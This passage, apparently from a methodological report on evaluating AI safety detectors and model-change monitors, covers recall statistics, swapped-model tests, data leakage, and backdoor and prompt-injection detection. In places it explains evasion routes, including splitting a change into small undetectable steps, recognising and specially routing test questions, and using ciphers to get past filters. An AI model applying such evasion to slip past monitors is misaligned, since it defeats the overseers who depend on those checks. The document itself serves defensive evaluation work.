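Anyone who wants a change cleared can exploit this curve by splitting the change into small updates. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 3% over ten updates, by 0.1 percentage points each time. The evaluator compares every update with the one before it, using 3,800 fresh outputs per version. Detecting the first update reliably would take 315,000 per version. With 3,800, each update has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% for an update that changed nothing. Over all ten updates, the evaluator has a 46% chance of getting at least one alarm, compared with 40% for ten updates that changed nothing.

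An evaluator can detect gradual change by keeping the original version's outputs and comparing every update with them as well as with the last version, so that the changes add up. The chance of detection is then 31% at the fifth update and 80% at the tenth. Ten comparisons also give ten chances of a false alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but the evaluator then needs about 6,500 outputs per version for an 80% chance of detection at the tenth update.

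Legitimate improvements also add up, so a detector with a fixed baseline will eventually flag a version even though someone approved every step. Moving the baseline after each approval would stop these alarms, but it would also let large changes through again in small steps. It seems better to move the baseline only after someone has reviewed the total change. A corpus can test whether a detector misses gradual changes if it includes chains of small planted changes as well as single pairs.

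### Detecting a swapped or altered model

Many companies use a language model through an API, which lets them send requests to a provider's computers and get text back. They cannot inspect the model. A provider could save money by substituting a compressed copy or a cheaper model, and researchers have developed statistical tests to detect this.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where both have the same character or word fragment. If answers from different sources match at fewer positions than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. The threshold is set by simulating 1,000 comparisons of the trusted copy with itself.

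They then made deliberate changes for the test to detect. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. Its power was much lower when the only change was to store the weights with half as many bits. It detected every swap between unrelated models but had only 75% power for one pair within Meta's Llama family.

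Gao and colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of a Llama model, and flagged 11. They accepted two numerical precisions as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, which lowers recall. Some deviations were large, and Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as a different company's model would be.

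*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results with the same test. The test's power against compression of smaller models was below 20% and usually close to 5%, the rate at which a test at the 5% level flags a model that hasn't changed. The paper also found large differences between servers running the same model, so the test can raise false alarms.

Results like these are hard to compare when each team tests with its own changes. Chauvin and colleagues therefore built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, with changes of graded size. It deletes between a thousandth and all of the weights, adds random noise, or trains the model further on 1 to 512 conversations. For each of five models, they ran 1,000 comparisons of the original with itself and 1,000 with each altered copy.

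Researchers looked for the smallest fraction of a model's weights that had to be deleted before each detection method reliably reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.9. Model Equality Testing required deleting half the weights, and comparing scores on 100 algebra questions required deleting a sixteenth. The researchers' own method required a thousandth or less. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its response, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach provided those probabilities.

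A detection curve plotted against training steps would depend on the kind of training. In one small model, a single step with LoRA, a popular training method that uses fewer resources, moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. LoRA training was also harder for all the methods to detect. Neither the number of steps nor the distance the weights moved measures how much worse the model's answers became.

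### Harmless variation and partial swaps

Honest providers running the same model may choose different levels of randomness, discourage repetition or add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats many of these choices as benign. Its test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Because a provider's settings tend to shift the whole batch, the test first adjusts for any such shift, then counts the answers that still look very surprising.

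The test's threshold was set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model. On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Without the configurations that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Leaving one common setting out of the legitimate configurations can therefore lead the test to flag an honest provider.

A wider benign set also lowers recall. When Mei and colleagues set thresholds for Model Equality Testing in the same way, it never detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests. The Rank-based Uniformity Test never detected the swap either. It ranks each API answer against typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. Both results call for some caution because Mei and colleagues adapted these rival methods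 themselves.

Their own method detected partial swaps of the model Qwen3.8-27B at very different rates, even with the same 200 requests:

| Substitute and type of answer | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

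A 10% swap puts about 20 substitute answers among the 200. For short answers, the test raises an alarm if more than seven of the 200 look very odd, so a substitute that mostly writes like the advertised model goes undetected. Doubling the sample to 400 raised the 33% to 62%, but did not improve the result in the last row. The outside provider's copy of Qwen3.6-27B was much easier to detect in long answers, at 69% for a 10% swap. The test may therefore be partly detecting how a provider runs the substitute, rather than which model it is.

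Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour many times and compare how often it picks each. They report high detection rates when one model fully replaces another, across 240 pairs of models and with 250 requests per audit. A change in settings alone could also trigger a flag, and they concede that text answers cannot reveal the cause of a difference. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly compares the tools an AI agent chooses.

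Zhang and colleagues ask a model for random numbers and strings, and use a pilot to work out how many requests an audit needs. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, their test had an average power of 85% with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work. Recall over all possible swaps would have to count the excluded pairs, many of which the test would presumably miss.

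In all of these planted swaps, the provider treats test requests like any others. Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model. An evaluator can add this behaviour to the test cases too, and a detector with fixed, conspicuous questions would probably do badly on it.

### Monitoring over time

Chauvin and colleagues also used their method on real providers, checking 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 samples with the previous 24 and flagged a difference only if it was far above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. These comparisons could miss a gradual change, because the baseline changes with the model.

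*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses a fixed baseline. The researchers search for prompts where the model's two likeliest first words are almost tied, so that a tiny change to the model alters which is likelier. They store 50 answers to each prompt and compare all later answers with those. When the planted change was a single step of further training, the area under the ROC curve was 0.87.

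They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's public changelog. They counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. This rule filters out brief noise, but it also delays detection by at least four days and misses shorter faults.

Neither monitoring period yields a recall figure, because nobody outside the providers knows how many changes took place. When the group asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

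### Faults that degraded Claude

Providers can also fail to notice changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 by mistake to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic made this fault much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. A third arose when new code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most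 likely next word.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releases them to small groups first. It admits its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also blames its heavy reliance on noisy evaluations.

The small share of affected requests would have made detection hard even for a good benchmark. Suppose a normal server fails 20% of the questions and a wrongly configured one fails 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 980,000 answers per version. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises by 3.2 points and about 2,600 answers are enough. Both figures assume that the benchmark questions are routed like users' requests. If the questions go straight to a healthy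 server, the benchmark can't detect the fault, however many questions it includes.

Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. More frequent and persistent reports led it to investigate in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its system, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

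Similar problems occurred again in March and April 2026, in the coding product Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes and reports that neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

* *Less reasoning by default.* On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model thinks before answering. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it considered the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected this change, so the dispute was about whether it was material.

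* *Lost reasoning.* From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A test pair for this fault would need an idle session, which an ordinary set of coding questions does not include.

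* *Shorter answers.* On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers brief, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation it removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says the brevity instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions. Testing each new line against the previous version can miss this kind of combined effect, just as it misses a change split into ten steps. Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every future change to these instructions. Also comparing the full instructions with an older, fixed version would show whether several small edits had added up to a larger decline.

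## Keeping the corpus independent of the detector

A corpus measures recall on new cases only if it is *held out*, meaning that nothing in it influenced the detector's training, tuning or threshold. Even a corpus with careful labels and a good range of attack families can lose this property, sometimes without anyone noticing. The detector then tends to score too well, and no one can tell from the score alone.

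### How test cases leak into the detector

The most obvious leak is a test case that also appears in the training data. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-duplicates are harder because someone has to decide how much similarity to allow. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small model that flags harmful text in Russian and English. The team screened its training data for short runs of characters or words that also occurred in four test sets. An early rule based on runs of four characters threw out 92–96% of the candidate training texts, so they replaced it with more lenient ones. A later audit found that 21.3% of the prompts in one of the four sets still overlapped with the training data.

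The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The screening had not covered that set, and some of the training data came from the same original collection. An English set with the same 4,417 attacks in translation overlapped by only 0.07%, because the audit compared texts only within the same language. A model trained on both languages may still have learned from the Russian versions.

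Leaks also occur when the same people or programs produce both the training and the test cases. One disguise in Oblakov and colleagues' tests swaps letters as if typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The training data originally used a slightly different swap, and the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised in the test's version. After the team matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. This is a real improvement against that swap, but attackers may use another one. The model missed 30.7% of harmful requests in an informal rewording that the training data did not include.

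A team that writes its own tests may favour its own detector without meaning to. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third of 35 detectors on 19 test groups, three of which its developers had written. It came fifth on the 16 public groups alone.

Choosing the threshold on the test cases is another form of leakage. If evaluators lower the threshold until the detector flags 360 of 400 test cases, they have chosen the resulting 90% recall rather than measured it. The distortion is usually small when one threshold applies to many cases. Oblakov and colleagues measured it using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over harmful and harmless texts. Picking the best threshold separately for each of three test sets raised the score by at most 0.003. On a subset of 945 chatbot replies, of which only 61 were harmful, tuning the threshold raised it by 0.061. Part of that gain may be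 real, but measuring how much would require testing the tuned threshold on new replies.

Finally, developers may read the misses and fix them. This is good engineering, but they then need other cases to measure recall. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 400 cases and its developers write a rule for each one. If each rule works only on the exact text that prompted it, recall on new cases is still 90%. If the rules also catch half of the similar cases elsewhere, recall is 95%. The detector scores 100% on the corpus either way. Developers can still use the corpus to check whether a later version brings back an old fault.

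### What each kind of split measures

Evaluators usually collect one set of cases and split it into training and test parts, and what the result means depends on how they split it.

| Split | What stays out of training | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual cases | How well does the detector recognise more cases like those it trained on? |
| By family | Whole attack families | How well does it handle a kind of attack it has never met? |
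| By time | Everything after a chosen date | How well would it have handled later cases if the operator had installed it on that date? |
| By source | Whole datasets, websites or authors | Does it still work on cases that somebody else collected? |

When cases come in families, a random split into training and test sets overstates how well a detector handles new families. Suppose each family has three cases and the evaluator assigns 80% of all cases to training at random. A test case then has a 96% chance of having at least one relative in the training data. With five cases per family, the chance is over 99%. The test set therefore contains almost no new families, even if the detector will encounter many in use.

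In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) trained a classifier to tell successful memory-poisoning attacks from failed ones in 2,520 sessions. In these attacks, an attacker plants an instruction in an AI agent's stored memory, and the agent may later retrieve it and act on it. Leong tested the classifier by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. With random folds, which can put related sessions in both the training and test data, the area under the ROC curve was 0.99. When related sessions were kept in the same fold, it fell to 0.907.

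Even the lower figure was too high, because the features that the classifier used took only 22 distinct combinations across the sessions, so the test mostly repeated combinations from training. A simple lookup table did as well as the classifier. When Leong kept the test combinations out of the training data, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the same answer.

### Malware and the effect of time

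The best-known demonstration of splitting by time comes from Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published classifiers with 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an F1 score of 0.91 for DREBIN and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. Training the classifiers on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016 lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

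These are F1 scores, so the fall could come from precision as well as recall. The time split also left the classifiers with one year of training data instead of most of three years' worth, which may account for some of the difference. Pendlebury and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for much of the fall, which is that malware writers release many variants of the same program, and one variant in the training data can be enough to recognise the others. Random folds put at least one sample of nearly every family into training, whereas an operator's detector has to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained.

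They propose three rules for a fair test:

* All training items must be older than all test items.
* Malicious and benign items must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the programming functions that were available when somebody wrote them.
* The share of malware in the test must be realistic. Breaking this rule inflates precision, and F1 with it, but leaves recall unchanged.

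A time split can also change which detector looks best. In cross-validation, a deep-learning classifier and DREBIN performed about equally well. Over the two later years, the deep-learning classifier averaged 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58. But DREBIN was better for the first few months, so an operator who retrained often might reasonably have preferred it. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found, however, that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

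More recent malware collections such as EMBER2024 have adopted the time split. A time split mixes new families with new variants of old ones in the proportion in which they appeared, so it comes closer than the other splits to what an operator would have experienced. Overall recall combines the two groups, but reporting recall separately for families that first appeared before and after the cut-off date distinguishes them.

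### Leaving out a whole source

Researchers who build detectors of malicious prompts often combine many public datasets, each with its own style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 of them, with 105,000 prompts in total. Two contain attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, and the chatbot's background instructions are the same in both. The study merged these two before holding out each dataset in turn for testing, because otherwise the detector would have trained on one while being tested on the other.

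Of the 17 datasets that remained, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. With a random split, a detector can label everything in those 11 correctly without learning anything about attacks, by learning to recognise the dataset, perhaps from its formatting or typical length. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth removes this shortcut, because the detector was not trained on the test dataset's style.

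*Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary splits overstate the area under the ROC curve by several points compared with leaving out one dataset at a time, and that many of the features involved are shortcuts of this kind. It also describes an evaluation that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets and then tests whether the threshold still works on the dataset left out. This test is more relevant to an operator, who has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. If the dataset left out contains only attacks, though, the test can measure recall but not the false-positive rate.

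The same precautions apply to change detectors. If builders make 58 altered copies of one language model, all 58 belong together in either the tuning set or the test set, because a detector tuned on some of them has already learned how the original behaves.

### Removing contaminated cases afterwards

An evaluator who discovers after training that test cases leaked into the training data can delete those cases and recalculate recall. Oblakov and colleagues did this for S-Eval, a public set of attacks on chatbots. About 10% of its items overlapped with their training data, all in one category of jailbreaks whose standard wording appeared there verbatim. Their model's recall was 0.806 on the full set, 0.996 on the contaminated category, and 0.784 on the other 9,000 attacks.

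Oblakov and colleagues point out that removing the contaminated category also removes an attack family, so the original figure and the lower one describe different tasks. The model may have scored 0.996 on that category because it had seen the wording before, or because these jailbreaks are easy to spot. Removing the category would lower the average in either case. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could write new jailbreaks of the same kind with wording that is absent from the training data. If recall on those was also near 0.996, the contamination made little difference.

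Deleting test items that overlap with the training data can also leave a score unchanged without showing that the score is independent. On the Russian prompt injections, the model missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so recall changed by less than 0.001 whichever items Oblakov and colleagues removed. They still decline to treat the recall of 0.999 as an independent estimate. Their audit could not detect translated or disguised copies, so the model may also have seen versions of some of the remaining attacks in training.

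### How much repeated testing inflates a score

Testing many versions of a detector on a corpus and keeping the one with the best score can make the corpus lose its independence, even if nobody trains on it or reads its cases.

The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary by chance. For n independent cases and a true recall of r, the standard error is

√(r × (1 − r) ÷ n).

With 400 cases and a recall of 90%, the standard error of the measured recall is 1.5 percentage points. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, all with a true recall of 90%, whose scores vary independently. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The expected excess is 1.7 points for five versions and 3.8 points for 100.

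In practice, versions of one detector tend to catch and miss the same cases, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.75, the excess for 20 versions drops by half, to 1.4 points. A team can avoid the excess by choosing the winner on half of the cases and reporting its recall on the other half. This raises the standard error to 2.1 points, because only 200 cases remain for the final measurement.

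This calculation assumes that the team prepared all 20 versions in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the harder case in which each result influences what the team tries next. The usual corrections for multiple testing no longer apply, because nobody can list the versions beforehand. A team that keeps every change that raises the score and reverses every change that lowers it gradually fits the detector to the test set, even if it sees only the score.

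### Restricting access to the test set

One remedy is to put the test set on a server that developers can't enter. The US intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in the TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Its aim was to detect trojans, hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The items to be sorted were therefore whole models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how the testing worked:

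1. NIST trained models with and without trojans, 19,264 in total, and typically divided each round's models into three sets.
2. It published the training set, so that the competing teams could build their detectors.
3. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the program on the secret test set, on a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score. Teams could submit about every 12 hours.
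5. NIST kept the third set, called the holdout, to check whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the test scores.

Sending the test models to the teams would have been simpler, but people could then have inspected them by hand. The limit of one submission every 12 hours only slows the process, because it still allows about 60 submissions a month. On the 400-case corpus above, the best of 60 independently varying versions would score about 3.5 points too high.

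NIST examined overfitting in detail for a round on image classifiers, with 288 models in the test set and another 288 in the holdout. Several detectors did better on the published training models than on the secret ones, so they had overfitted to the training data. Their test scores were not significantly better than their holdout scores, which suggests that repeated submissions had done little harm. A small effect could have been missed, because if a detector is right 90% of the time, the difference between its scores on two sets of this size has a standard error of 2.5 points from chance alone. The rounds on large language models had no holdout, so NIST could not make the same check.

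Keeping the test set secret did not make its cases more varied. When Reese and colleagues ran detectors from one image-classification round on the models from other rounds, many did poorly. One team's detector did well on the third round's models but badly on those from the second and fourth. Its third-round score was a fair measure of performance on models built the same way, and a secret test set from that round could not show more than that. Another team's detectors generalised more broadly with each round, as the team encountered more kinds of trojan.

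A test server can also protect the corpus by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues show that if the server has given out k bits of information, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a detector fixed in advance. For a corpus of 2,000 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of overstating a fixed detector's recall by more than five points to about 0.005%. If developers first receive ten yes-or-no answers about whether recall is above 85%, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, so the chance that their next version scores more than five points too high is still below 5%. An exact score can take 2,001 values and carries about 11 bits, so after ten exact scores the bound is far above 100% and guarantees nothing, although actual overfitting may be much milder.

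Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout, often known as the reusable holdout. When applied to recall, the procedure takes a detector submitted by the developer and compares its recall on the training cases with its recall on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer receives only a confirmation. If they differ, the developer receives a figure with random noise added. The noise hides the contribution of individual cases, so the developer cannot learn much about any of them.

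The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times it can report a difference grows only with the square of that size. This suits a random split, where recall on the two parts should usually agree. If the holdout contains later attacks or new families, most detectors will do worse on it from the start, and each reported difference counts against the smaller limit. The guarantee also assumes independent cases, which a corpus full of variants does not provide.

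The strictest limit is to use a test set only once. Oblakov and colleagues kept no record of how often they had consulted three of their test sets during development, and warn that those results may be optimistic. They therefore reserved a fourth set and ran the finished model on it once. Recall on 156 harmful requests was 91%, about the same as or better than on the sets they had used repeatedly. However, the model flagged 40 of 71 harmless chatbot replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two earlier sets. The harmless replies in the reserved set were mostly role-play, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, but the reserved set did expose a weakness that the earlier sets had not.

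### Replacing a worn-out test set

Every corpus eventually stops being useful, either because developers have learned too much about it or because every new version scores close to 100%, which is called saturation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a standard set of requests for forbidden content that the company had used to test its chatbots. The new agent gave an acceptable answer in 98.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for measuring small changes in safety and announced that it would soon stop publishing results on it.

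Its replacement consists of longer conversations that OpenAI modelled on actual use. On this set, the agent scored between 80.3% and 98.9%. OpenAI also ran its older model o3 on the new set. The two models had performed equally well on the old set, but on the new one the agent scored 80.3% for threatening harassment and o3 scored 67.2%. Three weeks later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 showed a statistically significant decline on the new set from GPT-4o to one of the GPT-5 models in one category of hateful content.

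These tests measure how a chatbot answers, not what a detector flags, but a detector's corpus ages in the same way. The new set resembles real conversations in form, but OpenAI deliberately made it more difficult on average, so the lower scores do not mean that a fifth of actual conversations about harassment went wrong.

Replacing a corpus on a schedule is better than waiting for saturation, because leaks can spoil it long before scores reach 100%. An operator might add new cases every quarter and move the oldest held-out cases to the development set, where developers can read them freely. Running the current detector on both the old and new corpus at each replacement shows how much of any jump in recall comes from the change in cases.

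### Effective sample size

Even a properly held-out corpus gives only an estimate, and the number of cases limits its precision. If a detector catches 57 of 60 cases, its measured recall is 95%. The simplest 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better near 0% and 100%. Its limits are

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n),

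where p is the measured recall, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 57 of 60, it runs from about 86% to 98%. A claim that the detector catches at least 90% of such cases would go beyond this evidence.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Five rewordings of one attack are not, because a detector that catches one will probably catch the others. Statisticians describe this with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For clusters of equal size, it is

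n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose the 60 cases are five rewordings of each of 12 attacks and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 20, and the interval for 95% recall widens to about 76% to 99%.

Leong's study shows how much this can matter. In 141 successful attacks from one experiment, the agent's software supplied the poisoned memory automatically. None left the trace that the detector looks for, a logged retrieval from memory before the agent sends data out. When a detector catches nothing, the upper Wilson limit on recall simplifies to 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84). If the 141 attacks were independent, the limit would be 2.65%. But they came from only nine clusters of similar scenarios, and with n = 9 the limit is 29.9%.

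Leong relies on the second figure because the experiment's design does not justify treating the attacks as independent. This is the most cautious figure, since it counts all attacks in a cluster as one. With a correlation of 0.5 and clusters of equal size, the 141 attacks would count as about 17 independent attacks, and the limit would be 18.5%. Leong can't estimate the correlation from the data because every outcome was the same.

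Perfect scores need the same correction. In the matching experiment, where the agent had to look up the memory itself, all 80 successful attacks left the trace. The lower confidence limit for recall is 95% if the 80 attacks are independent, but 72% if each of the ten clusters they came from counts as one observation.

Clusters can be hard to recognise in advance. Leong planned 36 scenarios for these experiments, but a later check showed that one of the factors meant to vary them had no effect, leaving only 12 distinct scenarios. Adding variants is a poor remedy, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With nine clusters and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 18 cases. It is therefore better to add new attacks before adding more versions of old ones.

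## When a recall figure carries over to deployment

Recall measured on a test corpus describes only the cases in that corpus, even if the team has kept the corpus held out, removed the near-duplicates and measured recall to within two points. An operator needs the recall on the cases people will send next month, which can be much higher or lower, often because the attack families occur in different proportions.

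### Recall under different attack mixes

Overall recall is the average of the recalls on the separate families, weighted by how common each family is. If family i makes up a share wᵢ of all cases and the detector flags a share rᵢ of that family, then for k families

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Of N cases, N × wᵢ belong to family i, and the detector flags N × wᵢ × rᵢ of them. Adding these flagged cases across families and dividing by N gives the formula for the overall share flagged.

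Take a filter for harmful requests that catches 98% of plain requests, 90% of reworded ones and 40% of those written in a cipher.

| Attack mix (plain / reworded / cipher) | Calculation | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced corpus, a third each | (98 + 90 + 40) ÷ 3 | 76% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 78.4 + 13.5 + 2.0 | 94% |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 9.8 + 18.0 + 28.0 | 56% |

Every row uses the same filter. Recall could fall from 94% to 56% for a single operator within weeks if attackers find out that ciphers work. Recall measured on the corpus would not change, because the corpus has a fixed mix of attacks. Recall for each attack family is therefore more useful than an overall figure, since readers can apply their own weights.

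If the mix is unknown, overall recall could be anywhere from the worst family's recall to the best family's, here 40% to 98%. Partial knowledge of the mix narrows this range considerably. If an operator is confident that ciphers make up at most a tenth of cases, the worst possible mix is one tenth ciphers and the rest reworded, so recall is at least 10% × 40% + 90% × 90%, or 85%. A better estimate of the mix requires a sample of cases from the field.

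The mix also affects how precise the estimate is. With 200 test cases per family and a known mix, the 95% margin of error on the filter's overall recall is about 1.7 percentage points under the 80/15/5 mix and 4.8 points under the 10/20/70 mix. The second margin is wider because that mix gives the most weight to ciphers, the family whose recall is least certain. Builders who worry that a family might spread should therefore give it extra test cases, even if it is rare today.

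Some cases in use will belong to no family in the corpus. If these make up a share u of all cases, and recall on the others is R, overall recall lies between

(1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u.

If recall on tested families is R = 94% and untested families make up u = 10% of cases, overall recall is between about 85%, if the detector misses every untested case, and about 95%, if it catches them all. The width of this range is always u, so more testing on known families can't narrow it. Someone who invents a new family to get past the detector pushes recall towards the lower end. A family that is new for other reasons may be easy to catch, as much of the new malware in EMBER2024 seems to have been.

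### What else has to match

The formula corrects for a different mix of families only if the detector's recall on each family is the same in deployment as in the test. Several other differences between the test and deployment can change that recall.

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Attack mix | Attackers switch to the family that the detector handles worst. |
| Difficulty within each family | Testers wrote blatant examples, and real users write subtle ones. |
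| Threshold and configuration | The operator raises the threshold after too many false alarms. |
| Input length and tools | The harmful passage sits in a long document, or an AI agent uses tools that are missing from the test. |
| Definition of a case | Testers counted only complete instructions, and the operator also cares about partial help. |

An operator can check the configuration by reading it and correct for the mix with the formula. The other mismatches usually require new test cases.

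Mismatched definitions are easy to overlook when a system has several stages. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent gives a recall of 96.0% for the fast classifier in the company's biology monitor, alongside the 83.8% for the reasoning model. The product of the two, about 80%, is the whole chain's recall on dangerous content only if the 96.0% holds for dangerous content in particular and the 83.8% holds for the dangerous content that the classifier passes on. But OpenAI counted anything about biology as a case for the classifier, including harmless questions, and measured its recall on data resembling ordinary traffic with synthetic labels. Dangerous exchanges may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than the average biology exchange.

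### Spectrum bias in medicine

A medical test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, can change with the mix of patients. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein and explains how the effect arises.

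Many diseases are a matter of degree. A doctor diagnoses diabetes, for example, when fasting blood sugar is above a cut-off, and every measurement contains some error. People far above the cut-off will still test positive, but a small error can cause the test to miss someone just above it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the people with the disease are close to the cut-off.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% in a population with many people near the cut-off and 98% in one where the sick and the healthy were further apart. Studies that take their patients from a hospital and their healthy controls from elsewhere tend to resemble the second population. In a hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in such a study and 72% in the general population. If a tenth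 of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the study's figures but only 50% based on the general population's, partly because the test also gives more false alarms in the general population.

The spectrum effect complicates the rule that recall does not depend on prevalence. Adding more healthy people to a study does not change sensitivity, but a clinic where the disease is rarer often sees milder cases too. Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears). The pooled trend they quote is for specificity. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of how well microscopy finds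 a stomach bacterium, notes that researchers seldom report real examples of changing sensitivity.

For example, *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test* reports that, in Kenyan hospitals, a common test for urinary infections had a sensitivity of 66.0% in women and 44.3% in men. The attack-mix formula also applies to patients. If those two figures held everywhere, the test would catch about 62% of infections in a clinic where women make up 80% of infected patients, and about 51% where they make up 30%. Sensitivity also differed by setting, at 69.2% in inpatients and 62.7% in outpatients.

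### Thresholds set on the wrong benign items

Recall is calculated only from cases, but it also depends on the benign items. An operator usually sets the threshold so that the detector flags no more than a fixed share of benign items, say 5%. If benign items score higher in real use than in the test, the detector will flag more than 5% of them. The operator then has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

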